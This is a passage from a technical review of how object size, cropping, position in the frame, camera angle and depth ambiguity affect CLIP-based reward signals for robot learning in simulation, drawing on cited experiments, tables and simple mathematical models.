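A crop adds detail only if the original camera image contains it. If the simulator renders images at 224 × 224 pixels, as in Luu and colleagues' experiments, a 16 cm crop from a 64 cm view contains 56 × 56 pixels. Software can enlarge the crop to 224 × 224, which makes the peg 28 pixels wide, but the added pixels are estimated from the original 7. A 640 × 480 image whose shorter side covers 64 cm has 15 pixels across the peg before any enlargement. The shorter side must be at least 896 pixels for the crop to fill CLIP's input without enlargement.

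Shi and colleagues prove that, in general, interpolation, which fills in pixels between the existing ones, can't add information about the object to an image that has already been shrunk. Cropping the object from the full-resolution original can add that information.

A higher-resolution camera doesn't help without a crop, because the preprocessing shrinks every frame to the same size. In *CIVET* (2025), a set of tests of how models recognise objects and their properties, raising the image size from 336 to 1,344 pixels on a side hardly changed CLIP's results. Shrinking the objects to a quarter of their size lowered accuracy in most cases, for CLIP and the other models.

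Enlarging an image can still help when it adds no detail, because it spreads the object over more patches. In *PCLM*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used an unmodified ViT-B/16 to locate small objects in photographs. They shrank each photo to 224 × 224 pixels, cut nine overlapping windows from the result, enlarged each window to twice its width and ran CLIP on each one separately. Each object then covered about four times as many patches, without any added detail. On three sets of scene photographs, this method located small objects 4.5 to 5.7 percentage points more accurately than enlarging the whole image, in a similar computing time.

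That result is encouraging for crops from low-resolution simulators, but it may not apply to a CLIP reward. Ye and colleagues used the patch vectors and ignored the class token, which the reward depends on. They also described each object with five example images instead of a sentence.

Newer models have the same two problems, too little detail and too small an object, so framing still matters if one of them replaces CLIP. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, asked seven models 601 questions about small details in large photos. Claude models shrink very large photos before processing them, and for those photos, adding enlarged tiles cut from the original raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points. For photos received at full size, tiles still added 12.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Vohra and Xu believe that this second gain comes from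 the object filling more of each image.

### A simple mixing model

A simplified model shows how pixel share could affect the reward. Suppose that the image embedding is a weighted average of two vectors, **o** for the object and **r** for the rest of the scene, and that the object's weight equals its pixel share w:

$$\mathbf{e}=\frac{w\,\mathbf{o}+(1-w)\,\mathbf{r}}{\|w\,\mathbf{o}+(1-w)\,\mathbf{r}\|}$$

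Treating an image's embedding as the sum of its objects' embeddings has some theoretical support. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a CLIP-like model to recognise both objects in a two-object image, the best image embedding is the sum of the two single-object embeddings, scaled to length 1. The derivation gives both objects equal weight, so weighting them by pixel share is an additional assumption.

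Let **g** be the embedding of the goal sentence, and let the task change the object's vector from $\mathbf{o}_0$ to $\mathbf{o}_1$. If w is small and the object's change has little to do with the rest of the scene, the scaling hardly matters, and the reward changes by about

$$\Delta R \approx w\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{o}_1-\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{o}_0)$$

The difference between success and failure is thus proportional to the object's share of the picture. Here are some invented numbers. Suppose that completing a task would raise the score by 0.06 if the object filled the whole frame, and that shadows and arm movements shift the score by about 0.001 from one frame to the next:

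| Object | Pixel share | Change in score | Compared with the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer front | 10% | 0.006 | 6 times as large |
| Peg in the 64 cm view | 0.1% | 0.00006 | 6% as large |
| Peg in the 16 cm crop | 1.6% | 0.0009 | About equal |

Cropping the image of the peg helps because it increases the signal while leaving the noise roughly the same. Multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 without cropping wouldn't help, because the noise would grow as much as the signal. Cropping could also reduce the noise if it removes a moving shadow, or increase it if the gripper then fills half the picture.

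Because the model is a sum, it doesn't represent where the object is, and cropping can't fix that. If a robot pushes a cube across the table and the cube looks the same throughout, **o**, **r** and w don't change, and neither does the reward. Real CLIP models encode the position of each patch, so their embeddings change somewhat when an object moves. But Kang and colleagues argue that no embedding of this kind can correctly represent both the objects in a scene and their spatial relations. On a test of relations such as "left of" and "under", two CLIP models chose the right caption about 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For a task such as stacking one cube on another, a tighter view makes the cubes more prominent, but it doesn't necessarily make the embedding reflect their arrangement any better.

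CLIP's attention doesn't weight objects by their area, so a model that assumes it does can overestimate or underestimate an object's influence. A bright red cube might count for much more than its pixel share, and a grey peg on a grey table for much less. Chickering and colleagues argue that CLIP works best when objects appear at a middle scale, because its training images have a fixed size and mostly show things at ordinary distances. In their illustration, an elephant that fits inside a single patch is an unrecognisable blob, and an extreme close-up of its skin may be equally hard to identify. A crop that fills the frame with a metal peg could have the same problem as the close-up, since few captions on the web describe such a picture.

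The embedding can also contain information that the comparison with a sentence misses, so a poor reward for a small object doesn't prove that the embedding contains no information about it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested whether a simple classifier could identify an object's properties from CLIP's image embedding. In simulated scenes with two objects, the classifier was right about 90% of the time. With many objects, this fell to about 60%, still well above chance. This fits Cui and colleagues' result for the stove knobs, where comparing pictures of the same kitchen revealed a small change that other kinds of goal missed.

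### Evidence on object size

*DetailCLIP* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an early measurement of the size effect. The researchers used CLIP to search LVIS, a large set of labelled everyday photos, by object name, then repeated the search on subsets that excluded photos with large objects. CLIP's score for the top result (recall at 1) was 8.63% with no limit on size. It fell to 5.75% when the largest object covered at most a tenth of the photo, and to 3.98% when it covered at most a hundredth.

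CLIP therefore lost a little over half its performance when the size limit fell by a factor of 100. The mixing model's proportional decline is much steeper, but the two aren't directly comparable because recall depends on how an image ranks against others. An object with a weak signal can still rank first if the competing signals are weaker. Photos without any large object also tend to be crowded or taken from far away, so size may not explain the whole decline.

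Detection scores tell a similar story. An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score, and some detectors base this score on how well the box matches a phrase. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, compared the scores of small objects (less than 32 × 32 pixels in area) and large ones (at least 96 × 96) using the same kind of phrase, such as "a dog":

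| Detector | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 0.180 | 0.520 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.085 | 0.279 |
| YOLO-World | 0.145 | 0.615 |

They explain this with a different mechanism from the mixing model. A detector's vector for a region averages features over the region's pixels, and averaging over fewer pixels leaves more noise. The noise turns the vector away from its proper direction, which lowers the expected cosine:

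$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]\approx\cos\theta\left(1-\frac{\kappa}{2a}\right)$$

Here θ is the angle between the noise-free vector and the phrase, a is the region's area in pixels and κ measures the noise. Multiplying the area by 16 would divide the loss by 16.

In the same study, Soon and Hsieh replaced a specific phrase with a vague one ("an object"), and GroundingDINO's score fell by 0.22 for large objects but only by 0.10 for small ones. Small size thus reduced the difference between a good and a poor description, as well as the score itself. The smaller difference is more relevant to a reward, which depends on how scores differ. However, the study changed the phrase and kept the picture the same, whereas in a robot task the picture changes and the phrase stays the same.

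These detectors score single regions and each adds its own trained layers, so the figures can't be applied to CLIP's whole-image cosine similarity. The small and large objects also came from different photos, so they may differ in more than size. A distant bird, for example, is often blurred or half hidden.

The most direct evidence that crops help CLIP comes from image search. In *Patch-wise Retrieval*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025) searched for photos containing the same object as a query picture. They compared two ways of scoring each photo against the query, one using CLIP's embedding of the whole photo and the other using the best-matching crop from a regular grid. Using crops raised average precision, which measures how near the top the correct photos rank, from 73.8% to 87.6% on one test collection and from 31.6% to 53.4% on another. In their examples, the crops recovered small and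 off-centre objects that the whole-photo search missed.

Gains of 14 and 22 points are large, and they came from the same CLIP model with no further training. However, the query was a picture instead of a sentence, and the method could choose the best of many crops. Choosing the highest-scoring crop is reasonable for checking whether an object is somewhere in the photo. In reinforcement learning, it would give the robot more ways to score highly by accident, since any crop that resembled the goal would count.

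### The centre of the frame

The mixing model does not account for an object's position, which has a strong effect on CLIP. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, tested CLIP on photos of a household object on, under or beside a table or chair. CLIP had to label each photo as containing the object, the furniture, both, or something else, and "both" was always correct. The object is usually near the centre of the photo when it is on the furniture and away from the centre otherwise.

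| Model | Object near the centre | Object off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% |

The 10.5% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model systematically scored a wrong answer above the correct one. In the example that Chew and colleagues show, that wrong answer names only the chair in the middle.

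An object under a table may also be darker or partly hidden, so the photos alone don't isolate the effect of position. Chew and colleagues therefore also pasted small pictures of objects onto textured backgrounds, changing only the position at each size. Accuracy rose with object size, but at every size it was lower near the edge than in the centre.

Their analysis also suggests that information about objects near the edge gets lost in pooling. They broke down the image embedding into a weighted list of words. For a photo of a dog in the middle of a table, "dog" was one of the top three words. When the dog was at the edge, "dog" disappeared from the top of the list and "table" got more weight. In the network's last layer, the class token drew mainly on the central patches. Other patch vectors still contained information from objects near the edge, but pooling discarded those vectors.

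Sources disagree on whether higher resolution reduces this bias. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) found that smaller patches and a larger input both reduced it in CLIP's image network. In the household photos, a larger input narrowed the gap between central and off-centre objects from 34.5 to 30.0 points for one model, but widened it from 53.5 to 56.0 for another. Dividing the image into more patches probably helps some models, but not reliably.

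A bias towards the centre of the image could distort a robot's reward during a task. If the robot pushes a cube from the middle of the picture to a target near the edge, CLIP's response to the cube may weaken just as the robot succeeds. If the target is in the middle, the score may rise for a reason unrelated to the goal sentence, and the reward will seem good until someone moves the target. No robot experiment described so far tested this, but it would be easy to check by moving the camera sideways and scoring the same states again.

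The bias also complicates any test of cropping, because a crop around an object usually makes it larger and moves it to the centre, and either change could cause an improvement. The same is true of Wang and colleagues' decision to place the target object near the middle of the image. To separate the effects, an experiment would need to include crops of the same width with the object near the edge.

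### Dominant objects

CLIP can miss a fully visible object when the image also contains a larger or more striking one. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, tested CLIP on MS-COCO, a set of photos that usually contain several kinds of object. CLIP's mean average precision across all 80 kinds was 36.9%, well below the 65.8% they had expected based on how often its first choice was correct. CLIP usually identified the most prominent object correctly but was much worse at identifying the rest.

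Part of that gap may come from how they scored CLIP's outputs. They converted the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, so a high score for "person" lowers the score for "fork". A plain CLIP reward uses the raw cosine similarity, so one sentence's score doesn't affect another's. However, the results for off-centre objects suggest that objects still compete for influence on the single image embedding.

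As a remedy, Chen and colleagues took random crops of each photo and combined the scores. A crop can remove all or part of the dominant object, leaving a small object to fill more of the remaining image.

The robot is often the dominant object in its camera image. An arm can cover a fifth of the picture and move in every frame, while the peg covers a thousandth. This is the worst case in the mixing model, because the largest changes in the image come from something the goal sentence may not mention. It is another reason to make the arm transparent, as Wang and colleagues did, besides keeping it from blocking the view. Cropping can also reduce the problem, but only until the gripper enters the cropped area, which it must do to hold the peg.

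### Six episodes from *Reward-Zero*

The ordering test described earlier is the closest thing to robot evidence on object size. It used six episodes of four frames each from ManiSkill, a robot simulator. Two episodes showed a robot opening a drawer. The other four showed a four-legged robot walking to a target, an arm pushing a cube to a target, an arm inserting a peg and an arm stacking a red cube on a green one. Zhang and colleagues scored the frames with ViT-B/32 and counted a step between neighbouring frames as correct if it gave a reward above 0.001.

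The score passed on 13 of the 18 steps (72%). It was strong and rose steadily in the drawer and walking episodes, where much of the picture changes. It was noisier and had a smaller range in peg insertion and cube stacking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the signal is better when the change is more visually prominent, and they suggest a model with smaller patches for fine tasks. Even with the 16-pixel patches of ViT-B/16, the 7-pixel peg would be less than half a patch wide.

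The mixing model predicts this pattern, but the sample is tiny. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 49% to 88% if the 18 steps were independent, but they aren't, because each episode supplies three of them. Each fine task had only one episode, so an unlucky camera position or starting arrangement could explain a poor score.

The score's correction, which subtracts 0.3 times the similarity to the first frame, also makes the test easier to pass. The first frame has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the correction raises the score of any later frame that looks different, whatever the goal sentence is. If the similarity drops to 0.95, the score rises by 0.015, which is 15 times the threshold. This favours the first step of every episode (6 of the 18 steps) and the direct jump from start to finish, which the score got right in all six episodes. Zhang and colleagues give results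 only for the combined score, so the contribution of the goal sentence is unknown.

The tasks also differ in ways other than object size. The drawer's appearance changes during its task, whereas the cube only moves, so CLIP's weakness with spatial relations could make stacking harder at any size. The peg disappears into the hole as the robot succeeds, so the picture shows less and less of the object that the sentence names. Rescoring the same 24 frames with tighter crops, rendered at full resolution, would help separate these explanations. If size is the main problem, the peg's scores should improve much more than the drawer's.

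Zhang and colleagues then trained robots, including the walking robot, with the score and report faster learning and higher success rates. They added the CLIP score to a hand-written reward that already gave detailed guidance, so the results don't show that a robot could learn these tasks from CLIP alone. The walking robot's results also don't show how well the score works for small objects.

### What a crop costs

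A crop has to contain everything the goal sentence mentions. Suppose the peg starts 30 cm from the hole. A 16 cm crop around the hole doesn't show the peg until late in the task, and one around the peg doesn't show the hole. To show both from the start with a small margin, the crop has to be about 34 cm wide. The peg is then 13 pixels across, and its share of the pixels grows by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 16. The distance objects travel during the task therefore limits how much a fixed crop can help.

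Cropping out the gripper means the reward gives no guidance until contact, which is also the drawback of making the robot transparent. A close crop could work well for the last few centimetres of an insertion and be useless before that. Someone could use a wide view first and a crop later, but they would need a rule for when to switch, and scores from two different views aren't on the same scale. A sudden change in score at the switch might encourage the robot to trigger it or to avoid it.

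With a fixed crop, the robot can also change the image without doing the task, by pushing the object out of the frame. CLIP then scores an empty patch of table, and the reward may rise or fall depending on the sentence and the background.

A crop that follows the object avoids some of these problems, but it needs a way to find the object. In a simulator, the software can read the object's position directly. This uses the same information as a hand-written reward, which CLIP was supposed to make unnecessary. With a real camera, a detector has to find the object, and detectors have trouble with small objects too. In Soon and Hsieh's tests, GroundingDINO found half of the large objects with a confidence threshold of 0.476, but the threshold had to drop to 0.129 to find half of the small ones. A lower threshold also lets in more false detections, and each one would center the crop on the wrong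 thing. Ye and colleagues' method locates small objects better than the text-based methods they compared it with, but it first needs five example images with the object's outline marked.

A moving crop also changes the background in every frame, much like a camera on the robot's wrist. It keeps the object in the middle of the picture, which removes the centre bias but also most of the evidence of where the object is. This is fine for a goal such as "the drawer is open". For "the cube is at the target position", however, the cube would be in the middle of every frame, and only the surface around it would show whether the robot had moved it.

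## Why the same scene scores differently from different angles

An object's score can change when the camera moves around it, even if the object stays large, central and in full view. Cropping doesn't solve this, because it only enlarges the side facing the camera. How much this matters to a robot depends on whether the score changes by the same amount in every state.

### Offset and reordering

Here are some invented scores for the goal sentence "The cabinet drawer is fully open", from three fixed cameras that film the same attempt:

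| Camera | Drawer closed | Half open | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.240 | 0.243 | 0.246 |
| Left | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Overhead | 0.251 | 0.256 | 0.249 |

The left camera's scores are all 0.012 lower than the front camera's. Because the difference is constant, a robot trained in episodes of fixed length would learn the same behaviour with either camera.

The overhead camera gives the half-open drawer the highest score, so a robot trained with it would open the drawer halfway and stop. Bolting the camera in place wouldn't fix this. The overhead camera also has the highest scores overall, so someone who chose the camera whose pictures best matched the goal sentence would pick the only one of the three that puts the states in the wrong order.

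The score for state s from camera v can be split into three parts:

$$R(s,v)=a_v+b(s)+c(s,v)$$

The offset $a_v$ depends only on the camera, and b(s) depends only on the state. The remainder, c(s, v), captures how the camera affects the scores of particular states differently. It can cause the scores to rank states in the wrong order, or shrink the score differences between states without reordering them, which makes those differences harder to distinguish from noise.

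An offset does harm if it changes, which is one reason to prefer a fixed camera. Even a constant offset matters if the reward is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. With a threshold of 0.245, the reward from the front camera would be 1 only when the drawer is fully open. The reward from the left camera would always be 0, and the reward from the overhead camera would be 1 even when the drawer is closed.

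Offsets don't affect measures based on order. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a reward model on robot images, uses two such measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of states that the reward puts in the right order. Kendall's tau is that share minus the share of pairs in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are right. In the drawer example, tau is 1 for the front and left cameras and −1/3 for the overhead camera, where only one of the three pairs is right.

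### Familiar and unfamiliar angles

CLIP's training moves each photo's embedding closer to its caption's embedding, but it doesn't require photos of the same object from different sides to have similar embeddings. People mostly photograph a sofa from the front, at about eye level, and rarely from behind or directly above. If the training data contain few pictures of sofas from behind, the training does little to move the embedding of such a picture closer to that of the word "sofa". The picture's embedding may end up near the captions of other objects that look like a sofa from behind.

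Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) write in *Not all Views are Created Equal* that a model can, for example, mistake a mattress seen from the front for a closed laptop. They attribute this to the training data, which they say contain many more closed laptops than mattresses from that angle.

One study tested nine image networks, including CLIP, on 8,200 computer models of household products. Each product had 72 pictures, taken at 5-degree steps around it. For each view, the study measured the average cosine distance between its embedding and those of neighbouring views. It treated the 3% of views with the largest distances as unstable, meaning that a small camera movement changes the embedding a lot.

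They then sorted the unstable views into two groups. In an accidental view, the camera lines up with the object in a way that hides its shape, such as a painting seen edge-on. The other group consists of unusual angles that are probably rare in the training data. These are CLIP's results on the household products:

| Type of view | Correct label among CLIP's top five | Correct label from a trained classifier |
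|---|---|---|
| Stable | 68.7% | 89.6% |
| Unusual | 42.6% | 74.0% |
| Accidental | 3.0% | 63.2% |

The middle column compares the image embedding with the embeddings of category names, much as a CLIP reward compares it with a sentence. The last column shows the results of a simple linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings of other products. On accidental views, the classifier was right far more often than the comparison with names, so the image embedding still contained information about the object but no longer lay near the embedding of the right name.

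Guessing may explain part of that difference. If most accidental views show flat things such as paintings, the classifier could do well by answering "wall art" whenever an object appears as a thin line. The sorting was also rough, since CLIP's accidental group matched a person's labels only 69% of the time.

The comparison between networks supports the training-data explanation. The nine networks largely agreed on which views were accidental, with an average overlap of 0.52 (1 means identical sets), but the overlap for unusual angles was only 0.12. If geometry alone made an angle difficult, the networks should have agreed on both groups. They had different training data and methods, so it makes sense that the unfamiliar angles differed between them.

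Robot cameras aren't placed at random. One mounted squarely in front of a cabinet or directly above a table is more likely to hide an object's shape than a randomly placed camera, which would seldom have one of these unstable views.

The object can also turn while the camera stays still. When a robot opens a cupboard door by 90 degrees, a camera that faced the front of the door at the start ends up seeing it edge-on. If CLIP recognises the door less well from this less familiar angle, the score may fall as the door opens, so states closer to the goal can score lower than earlier ones.

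### Recognition from all around an object

Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition*, measured how much CLIP's recognition depends on viewing angle. They used about 41,500 computer models of objects from ShapeNet, in 55 categories. They viewed each object from a 12 × 12 grid of directions, 30 degrees apart, and had CLIP ViT-B/32 choose its category from the list of names.

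Accuracy averaged 23.8% over all viewing directions. With the best direction for each category, it averaged about 64%, or 40.1 percentage points higher. All the models in a category face the same way, and a direction had to work across the whole category to count as its best. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from a few images that happened to be easy to classify.

However, the average includes views that few people would choose for a robot camera, such as those from underneath, because the grid's twelve 30-degree steps in elevation make a full circle. The gap between a sensible camera position and the best one is therefore probably smaller than 40 points.

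For a more realistic test, Fan and colleagues used Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes. They placed a virtual camera up to 3 metres from each of 4,659 objects and circled each one in 30-degree steps at a single height. Accuracy was 26.8% from a random view and 40.2 percentage points higher from the best view.

The two gaps are almost equal, but they don't mean the same thing. In Habitat, the researchers picked each object's best view after seeing which views gave the right answer. If each of twelve views had an independent 26.8% chance of being right, about 98% of objects would have at least one correct view, but only 67% did. CLIP's answer clearly changed between views of the same object, but the test doesn't show that anyone could have found the good view in advance. Furniture also blocked some views, so the views differed in more than angle.

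Neither test distinguishes an offset in the rewards from a reordering of them. Recognition involves choosing among many labels for one picture, whereas rewards come from scoring many pictures against the same sentence. If a new angle lowered every label's score equally, recognition wouldn't change, but the reward would shift. An angle could also make a cabinet hard to recognise but still show clearly how far its drawer is open.

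These tests used a CLIP model from 2021, but newer models that learn from images and text aren't necessarily less sensitive to angle. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven image networks could outline real objects from new angles. The test stored labelled patch vectors from some views, then labelled each patch of a new view according to the most similar stored patches. The easiest version stored four views between 0 and 90 degrees, and the hardest stored only the view at 0 degrees.

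| Network | Four stored views | One stored view | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
| DINOv3 (trained without captions) | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |

The scores measure how much the predicted and true outlines overlap, with 1 as a perfect match. SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, scored lower and lost a larger share of its score. For all seven networks, accuracy fell most steeply over the first small changes in angle. But the test used patch vectors and no text, so it is weak evidence about the whole-image score that a reward depends on.

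*RMTL* measures something closer to a reward. Its six cameras gave different scores for the same instant even with Meta's PE-Core-bigG, a newer and much larger encoder from 2025. The cameras differed in distance as well as angle, though, so the size of the cube in the image could explain some of the disagreement. A comparison at a single instant also can't show whether the cameras would rank a series of states differently.

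### One episode, several cameras

Researchers have to film whole episodes from several angles to find out whether the camera angle changes how the score follows events. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, did this with a safety score for simulated vehicles and robots. The score compares each picture's average CLIP similarity to four captions describing safe driving with its similarity to four captions describing danger.

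They recorded episodes from policies that never received the score, so the score couldn't influence the driving. They then rendered every moment through four cameras and compared the scores shortly before the robot touched an obstacle with those from contact-free moments in the same episode. They standardised the scores within each episode, so a constant offset between cameras didn't affect the result.

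The table gives the average change in score, in standard deviations. A negative number means the score dropped before contact, as a safety score should, and an asterisk means the confidence interval excluded zero.

| Task | Robot's own view | From behind | Overhead, near | Overhead, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne (racing car) | −0.447* | −0.140 | −0.080 | −0.049 |
| CarButton1 | −0.217* | −0.149* | −0.223* | −0.121 |
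| PointGoal1 | −0.001 | +0.049 | −0.580* | −0.362* |

Only the driver's view gave a clear warning on the racetrack, while only the overhead views did in PointGoal1. Tetteh and Fleming had predicted that the robot's own view would also be informative in the other two tasks, but in PointGoal1 it wasn't. Views with more variable scores didn't necessarily give better warnings. On the racetrack, the camera behind the car produced the most variable scores but little warning.

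This is the clearest evidence among these studies that a fixed camera can determine whether a CLIP score responds to an event. It is better evidence of a weaker or missing signal than of a reversed one, since none of the increases before contact was clear. In the formula above, c(s, v) cancelled much of the useful change in some views, but the study didn't test whether c(s, v) put a whole series of states in the wrong order.

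Negating the four safe captions hardly changed the result. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly tracks how closely the picture resembles the racetrack scene that all eight captions describe, rather than measuring danger directly. A car that drifts off course changes the driver's view a lot and the overhead view only a little, which could explain why the driver's view worked best there. This suggests that the best camera for a CLIP reward may depend on the caption's wording as well as the task.

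The pattern also depended on the encoder. With the larger ViT-L/14, the driver's view kept its advantage on the racetrack, but the result for the near overhead camera reversed, so a camera chosen for one CLIP model may not suit another. Cui and colleagues' similarity curves differed between views of the same microwave openings. This also suggests that the camera affects more than the offset, but the curves were only examples.

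Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a case closer to a pure offset in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. They tested reward models trained on robot videos, including ReWiND, which estimates progress on a task described in words. When they zoomed in by a factor of 1.25 on a video of a robot pressing a button, ReWiND's reward still rose during the attempt but stayed below its level on the original video, and its average changed by 42%.

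A robot trained with the zoomed camera might have learned just as well despite the 42% change, because the reward still rose. The average mostly reflects the offset. The change would matter more if someone set a success threshold at one zoom setting and then applied it at another.

Removing the offset doesn't guarantee a good order. Shibata, Deguchi and Taguchi (2024), in *CLIP Feature-Based Randomized Control Using Images and Text for Multiple Tasks*, subtracted one image's embedding from another's and compared the difference with opposite instructions, such as opening and closing a drawer. Like Cui and colleagues' subtraction of the first frame, this removes whatever stays constant. They then checked how often the result pointed in the right direction for pairs of images from six simulated tasks:

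| Model | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 49% | 68% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 69% | 78% |
| ViT-B/32 after training on these tasks | 90% | 97% |

The unmodified ViT-B/32 was close to chance (50%) on several tasks. The large improvement after training shows that the pictures contained enough information to tell the directions apart. The camera was fixed, so the experiment can't show whether a different angle would have helped the original model. Shibata and colleagues left changes of camera position and angle to future work.

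### MARVL: separating the scene from the view

*MARVL* tries to remove the camera's influence from the embedding itself. Zhou and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings clustered by viewpoint. They also compared pictures of five Meta-World tasks with all five instructions. A useful reward model should match each picture best with its own instruction, but CLIP showed only a weak tendency to do so.

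The clustering doesn't show whether the camera shifted all the scores equally or changed their order. If the left camera moved every image's embedding by the same amount in the same direction, its images would form a separate group, but their scores could stay in the same order.

The remedy is a new scene encoder, trained to keep information about the robot and objects and discard information about the camera:

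1. A program takes moments from random robot movements and renders each one from several viewpoints. This gives 500 images, each labelled with its scene and view.
2. Two networks, both starting from CLIP ViT-B/32, process each image. One produces a scene code and the other a view code, each with 512 numbers.
3. A small third network, the decoder, tries to rebuild an image from a scene code and a view code that come from different pictures.
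4. Training adjusts the last four layers of the CLIP networks to improve the rebuilt images and to bring scene codes of the same moment closer together. Another part of the loss keeps each scene code close to its task's instruction and away from the others.
5. After about two hours of training, Zhou and colleagues discard the view encoder and use the scene encoder to compute rewards.

The swap in step 3 forces the two kinds of information apart. Suppose the decoder has to rebuild scene i from view m. It gets the scene code from a picture of scene i in another view, n, and the view code from a picture of another scene, j, in view m:

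$$\hat{o}_{i,m}=D\big(E_s(o_{i,n}),\,E_v(o_{j,m})\big)$$

Here o is an image, $E_s$ and $E_v$ are the scene and view encoders, and D is the decoder. For example, the decoder might rebuild an image of an open drawer seen from the left by combining the scene code of an open drawer seen from the front with the view code of a door seen from the left. The scene code has to contain the drawer's state, since the picture of the door doesn't show it.

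If two views of the same moment had exactly the same scene code, they would get the same score for any sentence, which would remove both the offset and any difference in order between the views. The shared order could still be wrong, because a half-open drawer could get the highest score from every camera. The text part of the loss trains the encoder to tell tasks apart, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button, but doesn't directly train it to tell a half-open drawer from a fully open one.

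After the training, embeddings grouped by task instead of viewpoint, and pictures matched their own instructions much better. For the pushing task, the correct instruction still came first, but the pictures had low similarity to every instruction, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the nearly empty scene.

The new encoder's score also stayed consistent and followed the robot's progress in the test that switched cameras every five steps. The original score jumped, but constant offsets between cameras could alone have caused that, so this test doesn't show that the original encoder scored states in the wrong order from any single camera. A separate plot of a correct button press is better evidence of that, because the original score often wavered or fell as the robot approached the goal.

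To turn the new encoder into a reward, Zhou and colleagues divided each task into stages, each with its own sentence and goal picture. They used a projection like the one in goal-baseline regularization to reduce changes unrelated to the current stage, and they suppressed low scores using a threshold based on the first 10,000 steps of training. They added the result to a true reward that the robot received only when it succeeded.

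On eight Meta-World tasks, robots trained with this combination succeeded more often and learned faster than those trained with earlier rewards based on vision-language models. Replacing the new scene encoder with the original one consistently worsened performance, which is the best evidence that the new encoder helped the robot learn, beyond making the curves look better. Removing the projection or the stages slowed learning but didn't lower final success.

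The benefit also carried over to Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot arm and graphics. The full method kept a high success rate there without further training of the encoder, while performance fell severely with the original encoder. This result is encouraging because an encoder trained on only 500 images could easily have learned details specific to Meta-World.

Zhou and colleagues also trained robots to press a button and open a drawer from three camera positions. The robots reached high success rates from all three, with some variation early in training. But they report this test only for the full method, so it doesn't show how much worse the original encoder would have done with the same changes. The true reward for success could also have made up for a poor view once the robot had succeeded a few times.

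## Depth, occlusion and policies that satisfy only the camera

Zhou and colleagues could train an encoder to ignore the camera's position because every view still showed the state of the task. But a single image may not show how far the gripper is from its target, or whether the fingers have closed on anything, and a better encoder can't reliably recover that missing information.

### Two points on one line of sight

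The pinhole model treats a camera as a single point that all the light passes through. A point that lies X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of the camera appears in the image at

$$x=\frac{fX}{Z}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels and x is the distance from the centre of the image. The same formula with Y in place of X gives the height. Only the ratio X/Z affects the position in the image, so all the points on a straight line through the lens share a pixel.

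Suppose the focal length f is 500 pixels and a robot has to touch a target 1.2 m in front of the camera and 12 cm to the side. The target appears 500 × 0.12 / 1.2 = 50 pixels from the image centre. The gripper is 1.0 m in front of the camera and 10 cm to the same side, so it appears 500 × 0.10 / 1.0 = 50 pixels from the centre. The two are 20 cm apart but fall on the same pixel. If the gripper were instead at the target's depth and 20 cm to one side of it, they would be 83 pixels apart in the image.

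A second camera at right angles to the first shows the missing 20 cm from the side. If it is also 1.2 m from the target, the gap is about 83 pixels in its image. Each camera narrows the gripper's position to a line, and the two lines cross at one point. If the second camera were only 10 degrees around the target from the first, the gap would be about 17 pixels.

### The depth cues that remain

A single picture still contains some evidence of depth. An object W metres wide spans fW/Z pixels, so the gripper looks smaller as it moves away from the camera. The table shows an 8 cm wide gripper at different distances along the line of sight. The last column applies if the software shrinks a 480-pixel-high frame to CLIP's usual 224 pixels.

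| Gripper's distance from the camera | True gap to the target | Gap in the front image | Gap in the side image | Gripper's width in CLIP's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 20 cm | 0 pixels | 83 pixels | 18.7 pixels |
| 1.10 m | 10 cm | 0 pixels | 42 pixels | 17.0 pixels |
| 1.15 m | 5 cm | 0 pixels | 21 pixels | 16.2 pixels |
| 1.20 m | 0 cm | 0 pixels | 0 pixels | 15.6 pixels |

Over the last 5 cm, the gripper's width changes by less than one pixel. An object's size in the image also reveals its distance only if its real size is known, because a small ball nearby and a large one further away can look the same.

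Overlap shows which object is in front, but not by how much. A gripper that covers the target could be 1 cm or 20 cm in front of it. Shadows can be more precise, because a gripper's shadow on the table marks the spot below the gripper. But shadows need suitable lighting and a surface to fall on, and the renderer has to draw them.

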